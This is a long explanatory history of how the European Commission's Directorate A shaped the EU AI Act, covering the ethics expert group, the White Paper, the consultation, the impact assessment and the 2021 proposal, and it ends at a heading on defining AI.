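# The European Commission's Directorate A and the Drafting of the EU AI Act

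## What was Directorate A, and what power did it have over EU law?

Directorate A, "Artificial Intelligence and Digital Industry", was a department of the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU). It belonged to the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), which handles digital policy. Its officials prepared the EU's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) and drafted the AI Act, which the Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens by their "trustworthiness". It permits "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, only when the system meets a list of requirements, and it makes companies tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. In June 2024 the Commission turned the directorate into the European AI Office, which enforces part of the Act.

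The directorate had no formal power over EU law and could not propose, amend or adopt anything in its own name. Its influence came from writing the first draft of the AI Act, which everyone who later changed the Act had to start from.

### From commissioner to unit

The Commission has one member from each EU country. These commissioners form the College, which makes decisions collectively. Each commissioner has a portfolio, and most portfolios come with one or more directorates-general, permanent departments that resemble national ministries. A civil servant called the director-general runs each department from day to day. Departments are divided into directorates, each led by a director, and directorates are divided into units, where officials do most of the drafting. A text on AI therefore went from a unit to the director, then to the director-general, and then to the commissioner's political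 staff before it reached the College.

Roberto Viola, an Italian engineer and former telecoms regulator, has been director-general of DG CNECT since 2015. When Ursula von der Leyen assembled a new Commission in 2019, her plan, the European Commission's *Allocation of portfolios and supporting services* (2019), placed DG CNECT under the commissioner for the internal market. She first chose Sylvie Goulard for that post, but Parliament rejected Goulard and Thierry Breton took the job. Directorate A therefore answered to Breton through Viola. Margrethe Vestager had a more senior title, Executive Vice-President for "A Europe fit for the Digital Age", and coordinated digital policy with staff from the Commission's Secretariat-General. But she directed only the competition department, so she was not Directorate A's line manager.

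### How the EU makes a regulation

The AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly in every EU member state, whereas a directive sets aims that each state must turn into national law. With few exceptions, only the Commission may propose either. The responsible Commission unit gathers evidence, consults interested parties and writes an impact assessment, an analysis of the options and their costs and benefits. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal panel, judges the quality of that analysis. Other departments and the Commission's Legal Service comment on the draft law and can force changes to it. The College of Commissioners then decides whether to adopt the text as the Commission's proposal.

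From that point, the legislators are the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council of the EU, which is made up of national ministers. Each works out its amendments. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to agree on a common text, which both Parliament and Council must approve. Officials from the drafting unit attend and advise but have no vote.

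Officials have the most discretion when they begin work on a proposal. In the European Commission's *Strategic Plan 2020-2024*, DG CNECT says it works under the supervision of the College of Commissioners and promises to base its proposals on the best available evidence and wide consultation. Within those duties, officials can still choose which options to compare, how to define the technology and what to put in the first draft.

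Officials can also try to set priorities. In an internal briefing book leaked in 2019, DG CNECT advised Vestager and Goulard to treat AI as one of their immediate priorities, according to *DG CONNECT's digital priorities addressed to Commissioners-elect Margarethe Vestager and Sylvie Goulard*, by the digital-security industry association Eurosmart. But the book followed four headings that von der Leyen had asked for, so it is hard to tell how far the officials were setting priorities themselves rather than filling in a politician's plan.

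EU constitutional law also limits the powers that a law can leave to the executive. Gabriele Mazzini, a lawyer on the directorate's drafting team, explained in IESE Insight's 2024 interview *Artificial intelligence in Europe* that the legislature has to fix the essential elements of a law, even though the executive can usually move faster. The drafters therefore could not write a short framework and leave the Commission to decide the substance later. They could only ask Parliament and Council to let the Commission update particular details. For example, the finished Act lets the Commission change the amount of computing power above which a general-purpose AI model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Parliament and Council added the rules on such models after ChatGPT appeared; Mazzini confirms that the 2021 proposal had none.

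### Money for industry and rules for AI

Directorate A's older role was to strengthen Europe's competitiveness by helping companies in every sector use digital innovations, grow and create jobs, according to *Lucilla Sioli*, European Forum Alpbach's biography of the directorate's director. It financed research in microelectronics, embedded software, robotics, AI and photonics (technology that uses light, such as lasers and optical sensors).

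Robotics funding gives an idea of the sums involved. Aarhus University's *Juha Heikkilä*, a profile of the official who ran the Robotics and Artificial Intelligence unit, puts the annual budget of the Commission's programme on cognitive systems, robotics and AI at €70–80 million. In 2014 the Commission also set up SPARC, a partnership with industry and researchers, and promised it up to €700 million from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. Viola (2017), in *Robotics will be a key driver of economic growth*, put the total at €2.8 billion including private investment.

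The same officials handled strategy and grants. In July 2018 Cécile Huet, the unit's deputy head, spoke at IJCAI-ECAI, a large AI research conference. *Artificial Intelligence strategy for Europe* (Huet, 2018), her slide deck, began with the Commission's new strategy, under the invitation "Be part of it!", and then covered funding: a shared online platform for AI tools, "digital innovation hubs" and future calls for research proposals. Researchers in the audience might receive some of this money, and a future AI law might also affect them.

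The directorate also came to draft laws alongside this work. ISES Global's *Lucilla Sioli* lists two laws among the director's responsibilities, the AI Act and the Chips Act. The Chips Act was largely industrial policy, meant to build up semiconductor production in Europe. Combining the two roles had the advantage that the drafters already knew the technology and the companies. It also meant that the people writing restrictions on AI worked in a department whose declared purpose was to help European industry adopt it.

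It is uncertain exactly when "Artificial Intelligence" entered the directorate's name. *Reorganisation of DG CNCT as from 1 July 2016*, from the industry platform EPoSS, notes that DG CNECT reorganised itself on that date. An undated biography from the European Internet Forum still calls Lucilla Sioli director for "Digital Industry" but already makes her directorate responsible for developing AI policy, so the directorate evidently worked on AI policy before its name included AI. A speaker biography for a 2020 event, *Dr. Lucilla Sioli*, uses the longer name.

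### The staff, and who wrote the Act

Sioli, an economist with two doctorates who joined the Commission in 1997, led the directorate. She had earlier headed the unit that published the EU's index of how digital each member state's economy is. Juha Heikkilä, a linguist by training, led the Robotics and Artificial Intelligence unit from 2014 and later became the Commission's adviser on AI, responsible for its international aspects. The OECD's *Juha Heikkilä* describes the unit as "instrumental" in the AI strategy of 2018 and in the "ecosystem of excellence", the White Paper's programme for investment and research. The White Paper, a consultation document published in February 2020, also set out a possible AI law as part of its programme for regulation, the "ecosystem of trust".

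Kilian Gross took over Unit A2, which developed and coordinated AI policy, on 16 January 2020. He had begun his Commission career in the Legal Service and had spent the previous four years on Commissioner Günther Oettinger's staff. Irina Orssich, a lawyer with experience in competition and state-aid law, was head of sector for AI policy, according to the OECD's *Irina Orssich*. Mazzini joined the Commission in August 2017 after eight years in the United States, five of them at a development project in sub-Saharan Africa. He became team leader for the AI Act and later criticised the finished law.

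Sources differ on who wrote the Act. IESE Insight calls Mazzini its "chief architect and lead author". A European Angel Summit speaker page, *Gabriele Mazzini*, says only that he "designed and co-drafted" the 2021 proposal and co-authored the White Paper. According to ZEW's *CV of Kilian Gross*, Unit A2 as a whole drafted the White Paper and "proposed" the legal framework, though strictly only the College could propose it. Berlucchi writes in *AI Act, Europe and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, an article for the Milan university where Sioli studied, that Sioli "led the work" under Breton's political guidance.

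Most of these descriptions come from speaker biographies or friendly interviews, which tend to be generous and are unlikely to understate what someone did, so the modest version of Mazzini's role is more believable. It also fits what is known of his colleagues. Lexxion's *Tatjana Evas* describes Evas, another legal officer in the unit, as a key member of the drafting and negotiating team who primarily oversaw technical requirements, standards, conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the law before sale), market surveillance and cybersecurity. Those subjects make up much of the rules for high-risk systems. Mazzini may well have designed the Act's structure, as both accounts of him suggest, but a team wrote it. Gross's part in the White Paper must have been limited because the Commission published it about a month after he arrived.

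### The starting position in 2017 and 2018

Parliament made the first strong demand for an EU law on AI, and it concerned robots. In January 2015 its Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group, which met ten times (Mańko, *New laws needed for robots*, 2017). On 16 February 2017 the full Parliament adopted the resulting resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). In it, Parliament asked the Commission for a directive on civil liability, a register of advanced robots and a study of whether to create a European agency for robotics and AI. Parliament can only ask for such a law, and the Commission may refuse if it gives its reasons.

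The resolution's best-known idea, electronic personhood, was a response to a problem in liability law. Under the existing rules, a victim could recover damages if a human, such as the robot's maker or user, could have foreseen and avoided the harm. A robot that learns from its own experience might cause harm that nobody could have foreseen, and the victim might then have no one to sue. Parliament asked the Commission to study several remedies, including compulsory insurance, like that for cars, and a compensation fund. The last was to create, "in the long run", a legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage". Parliament said that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human.

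Legal personality for robots met resistance even as a distant option. Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, wrote an open letter to the Commission in March 2018 that had 257 signatories by June. According to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), by a legal scholar who signed the letter, it disputed the premise that no human could be liable for a self-learning machine, and warned that a status modelled on natural persons might give robots rights that conflict with human rights. Lawyers at a seminar in Utrecht added that "autonomy" was too vague to carry legal consequences, and that human involvement in what robots did could still be traced. Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments' regarding liability* reports that a group of experts whom the Commission had asked to review liability rules also found legal personality for robots unnecessary,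 and the AI Act does not provide for it.

The Commission had been cautious from the start. In the plenary debate before the vote, Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, replied that EU law already covered robots through its rules on machinery, general product safety, medical devices and data protection, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*. The Commission was reviewing its product liability directive and wanted more testing and experience before it designed a legal framework. Viola was also cautious that December. He welcomed Parliament's recommendations but thought it "probably too far-fetched and speculative" to regulate the human-like AI of Hollywood films, and promised a comprehensive EU approach for early 2018.

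That approach came in April 2018. On 10 April, 24 member states and Norway signed a Declaration of Cooperation on AI, a political commitment without legal force. On 25 April the Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), as a communication, a document that announces the Commission's plans but binds nobody. Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence* summarises the strategy's three aims as more public and private investment, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. For the third aim, the Commission turned first to voluntary ethics guidelines, which a group of outside experts would write.

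Trade unions and business associations received the strategy fairly well, but BEUC, the European consumer organisation, did not. In *European Commission artificial intelligence plans postpone hard decisions to later* (2018), BEUC regretted that the Commission had made no clear commitment to update the rules on product safety and liability. This was a fair description of the text. Fourteen months after Parliament's request, there was still no draft law and no promise of one.

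The strategy led most directly to an investment plan. Orssich said in ITIF's *Irina Orssich* that negotiations with member states were to produce a coordinated plan with concrete actions, funded partly by new EU programmes. The Commission published the Coordinated Plan on AI in December 2018 and asked each government for a national AI strategy by mid-2019. Gross's unit later revised the plan, and the Commission released the new version on 21 April 2021, the same day as the draft AI Act.

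## How did the Commission move from voluntary ethics guidelines to planning a law?

Three weeks after the Commission published its AI strategy in April 2018, Members of the European Parliament asked Roberto Viola what would follow. He told them that DG CNECT planned no AI legislation before the Commission's term ended in autumn 2019, according to Petitjean's *Roberto Viola defends Commission's strategy on artificial intelligence to MEPs*. Less than two years after he spoke, his officials had drafted the outline of a law.

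### Why the Commission held back in 2018

Timing explains part of Viola's answer. Jean-Claude Juncker's Commission stopped making new legislative proposals in summer 2018 so that Parliament and Council could finish the ones they already had, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2019)218* (2019). An AI law would therefore have had to wait for the next Commission, whatever DG CNECT thought of it.

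The Commission also had reasons specific to AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, began to apply on 25 May 2018, nine days after Viola spoke. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar who coordinated the expert group inside DG CNECT, recalls that policymakers expected the GDPR to guard against the risks of AI, and that they could hardly call it outdated just as it took effect. Companies were also warning that regulation would stifle innovation and push Europe further behind the United States and China. According to Smuha (2025) in *The European Union's AI Act*, the Commission agreed with the companies and chose voluntary guidelines. That choice did not bind the next Commission, and Viola had ruled out a law only for about eighteen months.

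### The expert group

DG CNECT opened a call for experts on 9 March 2018, before the strategy appeared, and closed it a month later, according to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which reproduces the group's entry in the Commission's register. The contact address in the entry belongs to unit A1, the robotics and AI unit that Juha Heikkilä led, so Directorate A ran the group. The Commission wanted two documents from the group, a set of ethics guidelines and a set of recommendations on policy and investment. The entry also lists helping to prepare legislative proposals among the group's tasks, which means the Commission had not limited the experts to voluntary measures.

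The Commission picked 52 people from 28 countries for its expert group on AI, 44% of them women. A comparable expert group on digital technology and labour markets had nine members. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describes a hurried process. The group first met on 28 June 2018, had to deliver a draft by the end of the year and a final text by March, and held nine meetings in between. Some members complained about the timetable. The rules called for consensus, but any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. Nobody did, though a note on the first page of the guidelines said that members did not necessarily agree with every statement.

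Sources differ on how many of the 52 members came from industry. The published breakdown lists 23 from industry (44%), 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, while Smuha's 2025 chapter puts industry's share at "approximately 50%". In *No red lines*, an investigation based on interviews with members, Klöver and Fanta reach half by counting 23 members who worked for companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, plus three from lobby associations. Their count is more useful, because it would be odd to treat the director of a lobby association like DigitalEurope, which represents Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, as anything but an industry member. They found only four experts in ethics in the group.

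Members' formal affiliations are also not enough to show who was independent. The group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, which also had an employee in the group and belonged to DigitalEurope. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat, also received money from technology companies, according to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*. The Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data, so outsiders could not check for conflicts of interest.

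### What the Guidelines asked for

The group published a draft on 18 December 2018, received comments from more than 500 people and organisations, and released the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. It defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. From four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) it derived seven requirements:

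1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety, including accuracy and resilience to attack
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency, including the ability to trace and explain a system's decisions
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability, including audits and redress for people whom a system harms

A list of questions turned each requirement into something a developer could check. The group had wanted to try the questions on real systems before publishing them, but it ran out of time and instead persuaded the Commission to organise a pilot, which ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. The pilot led to the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment checklist that the group released in July 2020, when its mandate ended.

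The Commission endorsed the seven requirements on the day the Guidelines came out. It also gave itself a year to see whether companies would follow them or it would have to regulate, according to Agence Europe's *Ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*. It had already set up the European AI Alliance, an online forum for wider discussion, which the expert group steered and anyone could join. The forum had over 2,700 members by April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019), and later passed 4,000.

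### Red lines and "ethics washing"

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who had signed the Guidelines, made the best-known attack on them. In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them a compromise he was "not proud" of. He thought the text was "deliberately vague" and the idea of trustworthy AI was confused, because only people can be trustworthy. He also accused industry of "ethics washing", meaning that it cultivated ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) had already used the term for the way companies and governments treat ethics as an easy alternative to law.

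Metzinger's main evidence was what happened to the "red lines". The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and came up with several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members then pressed for the term to be removed, and the final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Another member, Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, gave a similar account and named DigitalEurope's director, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, as a driving force. DigitalEurope declined to comment. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had helped Metzinger with some late drafting that was also left out. He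 wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) that he shared Metzinger's disappointment.

The idea behind the red lines partly survived. The group kept a passage saying that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that developers should not go ahead with a system in a given form if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. Metzinger acknowledged this in his slides for a European Parliament event, *AI at the service of society* (Metzinger, 2019). The group moved covert AI, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons to a list of "critical concerns". It dropped the flat statement that particular uses are unacceptable, which was the useful part for anyone who later wanted to write a ban.

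Academics also pressed for cuts. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become highly intelligent and act independently of people. According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave if the section stayed. The group cut it down to a footnote. Smuha remembers members arguing about the subject until the last hour of the last meeting, and says the split was often not between industry and the other members.

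Smuha defended the Guidelines in her 2019 article. She argued that critics who objected to their being non-binding were blaming the wrong people, since the Commission had asked for a non-binding document. After commenters complained that the draft blurred ethics and law, she wrote, a small legal task force revised it and stressed that the Guidelines were not a substitute for regulation. She also argued that no faction could impose its views because the group decided by consensus. This last argument is weak because consensus also lets a faction block what it dislikes, which is what Metzinger complained of.

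Even Metzinger thought the Guidelines were the best document of their kind in the world. Gry Hasselbalch, another member, viewed them more favorably. *A human centric approach to AI* (Hasselbalch) presents the Guidelines' focus on human beings as part of a wider trend in European policy.

The group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared that the Guidelines would be late. Klöver and Fanta point out that this suited DigitalEurope, but the Juncker Commission had already stopped proposing new laws by then, so the suspension probably did little to delay regulation. The group's next report was a setback for anyone who hoped that the Guidelines would prevent a law altogether.

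### The June 2019 recommendations

The group published its *Policy and Investment Recommendations* on 26 June 2019, eleven weeks after the Guidelines. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who disagreed about the need for stricter laws, had shared responsibility for the drafting. The 33 recommendations, many of them about investment and skills, attracted much less attention than the Guidelines.

The group went considerably further on regulation, telling public authorities that compliance with the Guidelines should be mandatory for them. For companies whose systems could significantly affect people's lives, it asked the Commission to consider mandatory fundamental rights assessments, requirements that systems be traceable and auditable, and oversight before systems come into use. It wanted the rules to depend on the level of risk, with a precautionary approach to "unacceptable" risks. This brought back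 something close to the red lines, now as a matter for lawmakers. The wording was cautious in places ("consider", "explore"), but 52 people, up to half of them from industry, had now agreed that voluntary ethics guidelines were not enough.

### Where the decision to legislate came from

Some people in the Commission were thinking about regulation before the experts reported. On 30 April 2019 the Commission sent EU leaders its ideas for the next five years, ahead of their summit in Sibiu, Romania, on 9 May. In the section on fairness it wrote that a "robust regulatory framework should proactively address the ethical and legal questions" about AI. This is one sentence in a long paper, and "regulatory framework" might have meant only updating existing laws. An earlier passage on AI, under competitiveness, is about investment, data, talent and trust. Still, the outgoing Commission was recommending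 that its successor take up work it had itself declined to begin.

Ursula von der Leyen made the firm commitment to legislate. National leaders nominated her as Commission president on 2 July 2019, and Parliament elected her on 16 July. In the agenda she published to win the vote, she promised to propose EU legislation on the human and ethical effects of AI within her first 100 days in office (Pinsent Masons, 2019). She also wanted the legislation to cover how big data could create wealth for European businesses.

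Smuha's 2025 chapter concludes that "we will never know" whether the experts persuaded her. The timing makes it possible, since she wrote her agenda within weeks of the recommendations. But the Sibiu paper shows that the idea could reach the top of the Commission without the experts, and there is no public evidence that Directorate A pressed for the pledge. It seems most likely that the decision was political and that the recommendations made a law easier to promise, because they showed that even a group with many industry members could accept one.

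The Commission also did not wait for the results of its own trial. In April 2019 it had allowed a year to find out whether companies would follow the Guidelines. Three months later, when the pilot of the checklist had barely started, von der Leyen promised a law. She took office on the day the pilot ended. A failed test of voluntary ethics was therefore not the Commission's reason for turning to law.

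### The White Paper's two classes of risk

A hundred days from 1 December 2019 was too short a time to prepare the promised draft law with an impact assessment. The Commission instead published the White Paper on 19 February 2020, within the deadline.

The Commission's White Paper on AI proposed new obligations only for high-risk applications. An application would normally count as high-risk if it was used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use was also risky. Software that schedules hospital appointments would meet the first condition but usually not the second. A few uses, including recruitment and the remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features, would count as high-risk in any sector. High-risk systems would have to meet requirements based on the seven set out by the expert group and undergo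 a conformity assessment before sale. Makers of other systems could apply for a voluntary quality label.

A more finely graded model was already available. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, 16 experts who advised the federal government, had proposed a pyramid of five levels for algorithmic systems in October 2019:

| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
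| 2 | Some | Transparency duties, published risk assessments, checks after the event |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Also approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | Also continuous supervision, for instance through a live link to the regulator |
| 5 | Untenable | Full or partial ban |

The Commission's scheme was simpler for companies to understand, but a system just above its single boundary would face the full list of requirements, while one just below would face no new ones. The scheme also had no top level, and Smuha writes in 2025 that the Commission ignored the expert group's advice on unacceptable harm altogether. Two months after publication, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher from the group, similarly argued in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

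### The moratorium that disappeared

The Commission had at least considered a temporary ban on facial recognition in public spaces. In January 2020 Euractiv, a news site that covers EU policy, obtained a draft of the White Paper. Its report, which Eurasia Review republished as *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI 'White Paper'*, describes five regulatory options and the possible ban. The ban would have applied to companies and public authorities for perhaps three to five years, while the EU worked out how to assess the technology and manage its risks.

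The final White Paper contains no such ban. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) noted that "various stakeholders" objected to such a prohibitive approach as soon as the draft leaked, and that the Commission then dropped the idea, at least for the time being. Lobbying alone does not explain the decision, because the drafters had never been keen on the ban, even though the leak made it look like a plan. Slaughter and May's *European Commission unveils bold European approach to AI regulation* points out that they had written in the same draft that a ban might hold back the technology, and that it would be better for now to apply the GDPR fully.

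Instead of the ban, the Commission promised a broad European debate on when, if ever, facial recognition in public could be justified. Campaigners were not satisfied, and Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* quotes one who said it was urgent to stop mass surveillance technology from being deployed before anyone fully understood its effects. The Commission returned to the subject in its 2021 proposal.

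### What the consultation found

The public consultation on the White Paper ran until 14 June 2020 and drew 1,215 responses. The Commission later broke them down by type of respondent in its explanatory memorandum to the proposal:

| Respondents | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 406 | 33% |
| Companies and business associations | 352 | 29% |
| Civil society, including 22 trade unions | 160 | 13% |
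| Academic and research institutions | 152 | 13% |
| Public authorities | 73 | 6% |
| Others | 72 | 6% |

According to the Commission's summary of the consultation on AI, 42% of respondents asked for a new regulatory framework and another 33% thought existing laws might need changes. Only 3% considered current law fully sufficient. Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages don't measure public opinion. Directorate A could still cite them in support of new rules, because more than a quarter of respondents were businesses and hardly anyone had defended the status quo. Respondents agreed less about the two-class scheme, with 43% wanting to limit compulsory requirements to high-risk applications and 30% having doubts about doing so.

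### Governments and Parliament in October 2020

The national governments that would have to approve any law were wary. In June 2020 the D9+, a group of digitally advanced EU countries, declared that it would work with other member states on a joint position (D9+, 2020). That position reached the Commission in October, when *Politico* reported that 14 governments had asked it not to over-regulate AI. Denmark led the 14 signatories, which included France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands but not Germany or Italy.

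Ministers from Denmark and 13 other EU member states wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". Their paper, *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*, criticised the White Paper for judging risk by sector and application alone, which they said would classify too many systems as high-risk. They proposed considering both the severity and the probability of harm. Elsewhere they preferred "soft law", meaning self-regulation, technical standards and a voluntary European label that would let buyers recognise responsible products.

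Yet the same ministers welcomed a European framework, and supported legislation where existing law did not deal with a risk to individuals or society. They also wanted to avoid 27 different national regimes, which is an argument for an EU law. The Danish Government had taken the same position in its reply to the White Paper, accepting new rules for serious risks such as discriminatory decisions and irreversible injuries. The ministers' disagreement with the Commission was over how many systems the law should cover.

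Parliament, by contrast, wanted binding rules. On 20 October 2020 it adopted three resolutions on AI, covering ethics, civil liability and intellectual property. The ethics resolution passed by 559 votes to 44, with the full text of a proposed regulation attached. The regulation would have set binding duties for high-risk technologies, listed high-risk sectors and uses, and required a supervisory authority in each member state. In the liability resolution, Parliament asked that operators of high-risk systems pay for harm even when they were not at fault, up to €2 million for death or injury. It also said that AI systems did not need legal personality, dropping its 2017 idea of "electronic persons".

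Formally, the Commission could still refuse, as it could have in 2017. But von der Leyen had promised in her 2019 agenda to answer such requests from a majority of Parliament's members with a legislative act, and Directorate A was already working on one by then.

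## Why did the April 2021 proposal take the form it did?

On 18 November 2020, four weeks after Parliament adopted its resolutions, DG CNECT sent a draft impact assessment for the AI law to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board. The Board rejected it in December and approved a second version in March 2021. The published version, the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), is the fullest public record of the drafters' reasons. Directorate A almost certainly compiled it, since some of its footnotes link to a folder called "Shared Documents in Directorate A".

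### What the Scrutiny Board objected to

Both verdicts appear in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021). In December the Board complained that the drafters had focused on the legal form of each option and neglected its content. It asked for "a firm justification" for prohibiting the four practices and a clear basis for the list of high-risk systems. It also asked how anyone could reliably identify high risks in a technology that the drafters called complex and unpredictable, and how a changing list could give companies legal certainty.

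DG CNECT resubmitted the assessment on 23 February 2021. The Board approved it on 22 March but still found that the drafters had neither justified their cost figures nor given sources for them. The drafters had to deal with this before formally consulting other Commission departments, so they had at most 30 days for that consultation before the College adopted the proposal on 21 April.

Because of this history, the published reasons may not fully explain the drafters' original choices. The assessment's defence of the bans and its table of rejected alternatives respond to the Board's complaints. The drafters may have had these reasons all along without writing them down, or they may have found some of them afterwards.

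### The five options

| Option | What it would have done | Main objection or advantage, according to the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | Let companies certify their systems as trustworthy | Risky systems could stay outside it |
| Sector-by-sector rules | Regulate particular uses in separate laws | Slow, and likely to produce inconsistent rules |
| One law for high-risk AI | Set common requirements for listed uses | Concentrates the costs where the risks are |
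| The same law plus codes of conduct | Also encourage voluntary commitments for other AI | Preferred option |
| One law for all AI | Apply the requirements to every system | Out of proportion to the risk |

The drafters conceded that sector-by-sector rules would probably work better for the uses they covered, because lawmakers could tailor the rules to each sector. They objected that each law might define AI differently and that people would have no protection until lawmakers passed rules covering their situation.

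A law covering all AI scored highest on two of the four objectives, protecting people and enforcing the rules. The Commission rejected it because of the cost, which it estimated at about €3 billion in 2025, compared with €100–500 million for a law covering only high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), industry and public authorities agreed with limiting the requirements to high-risk systems, while citizens and civil society were more likely to disagree.

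The codes of conduct gave the preferred option its small advantage, although the Commission admitted that it did not know how many companies would use them. They replaced the voluntary label from the White Paper, even though the Council, Parliament and 14 governments had all supported the label in some form. The drafters thought that a label would cost small companies too much and that buyers might confuse it with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.

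### From ethics to legal requirements

The assessment reduced the expert group's seven ethics requirements to five legal ones: data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The drafters dealt with the seven as follows:

| Ethics Guidelines | Treatment in the proposal |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Kept as human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Kept as accuracy, robustness and security |
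| Privacy and data governance | Data governance kept; privacy left to existing data protection law |
| Transparency | Kept as duties to provide information and keep records |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Covered indirectly, through the quality of data |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Dropped as too vague and too hard to put into practice |
| Accountability | Covered by documentation; redress left to liability rules and existing law |

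The drafters kept what a company could test or document before selling a system. This made the requirements enforceable, but it also turned fairness largely into a question about data sets, although a system can also treat people unfairly for other reasons.

### AI as a product

The proposal follows the EU's method for regulating toys, lifts and medical devices. The law sets general requirements, standards organisations work out the technical details, and the manufacturer shows that its product complies before selling it. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement.

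EU constitutional law favoured this method because the EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, but Article 114 of its founding treaty lets it harmonise national rules that would otherwise obstruct the single market. The drafters therefore presented the proposal mainly as a way to prevent 27 different sets of rules. They had to base the restrictions on police use of facial recognition separately on the EU's power to legislate on data protection.

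The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) treats AI systems differently according to their use:

- **Prohibited practices.** The proposal bans harmful subliminal manipulation, harmful exploitation of vulnerable groups such as children, and social scoring by public authorities. It also bans police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public spaces. As the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, the police ban has exceptions, including for finding suspects in certain crimes and preventing terrorist attacks.
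- **High-risk systems.** One group consists of safety components in products that already need an outside check. The other consists of uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.
- **Disclosure duties.** People must know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and users must label deepfakes, with some exceptions.
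- **Everything else.** Companies have no new obligations but may adopt a code of conduct.

The drafters chose the uses in Annex III by screening a large pool, starting with 132 examples from an international standards report. They applied ten criteria, including how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and whether people could opt out. They abandoned the White Paper's test of high-risk sectors because they found that harmless and dangerous uses occur in the same sector. They admitted that representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce, so the list relied more on judgement than on measured harm and only partly answered the Board.

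### One system through the procedure

The Commission's own example of a high-risk use in employment was software that sorts CVs, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission proposes first ever legal framework to regulate AI*. A program that has learned from past hiring decisions and ranks job applicants would not be prohibited, but it would fall under Annex III. The adopted law treats such systems as high-risk because they may appreciably affect people's careers and livelihoods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*.

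The company could not avoid the rules by having a human recruiter make the final decision. In later guidance on the finished Act, the European Commission classifies a ranking tool as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions and could disadvantage women or people with disabilities.

Under the proposal, the company would have to:

1. check that its training data are relevant and representative, and look for bias
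2. document how the system works and make it keep logs automatically
3. tell employers what the system can and cannot do
4. design it so that a person can oversee it
5. test its accuracy, robustness and security
6. set up systems for managing quality and risk
7. carry out its own conformity assessment and enter the program in a public EU database

No outside body would inspect the program before sale. The employer would have to supervise its use, and the company would have to report serious incidents. National authorities could demand data and source code, order the program off the market or impose fines. If the program kept learning, the company would need a new assessment only for substantial changes it had not described in advance.

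The same program might also have to meet the disclosure duty, for instance if it interviewed applicants through a chatbot. Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar, warned in her comments on the proposal that this overlap between categories could confuse readers.

The Commission discussed a recruitment program that might be profitable only if its maker did not have to prevent it from discriminating against women. The drafters accepted that requiring this might drive the program off the EU market, because they thought non-discrimination should take priority over the lost business.

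### The problem of defining AI

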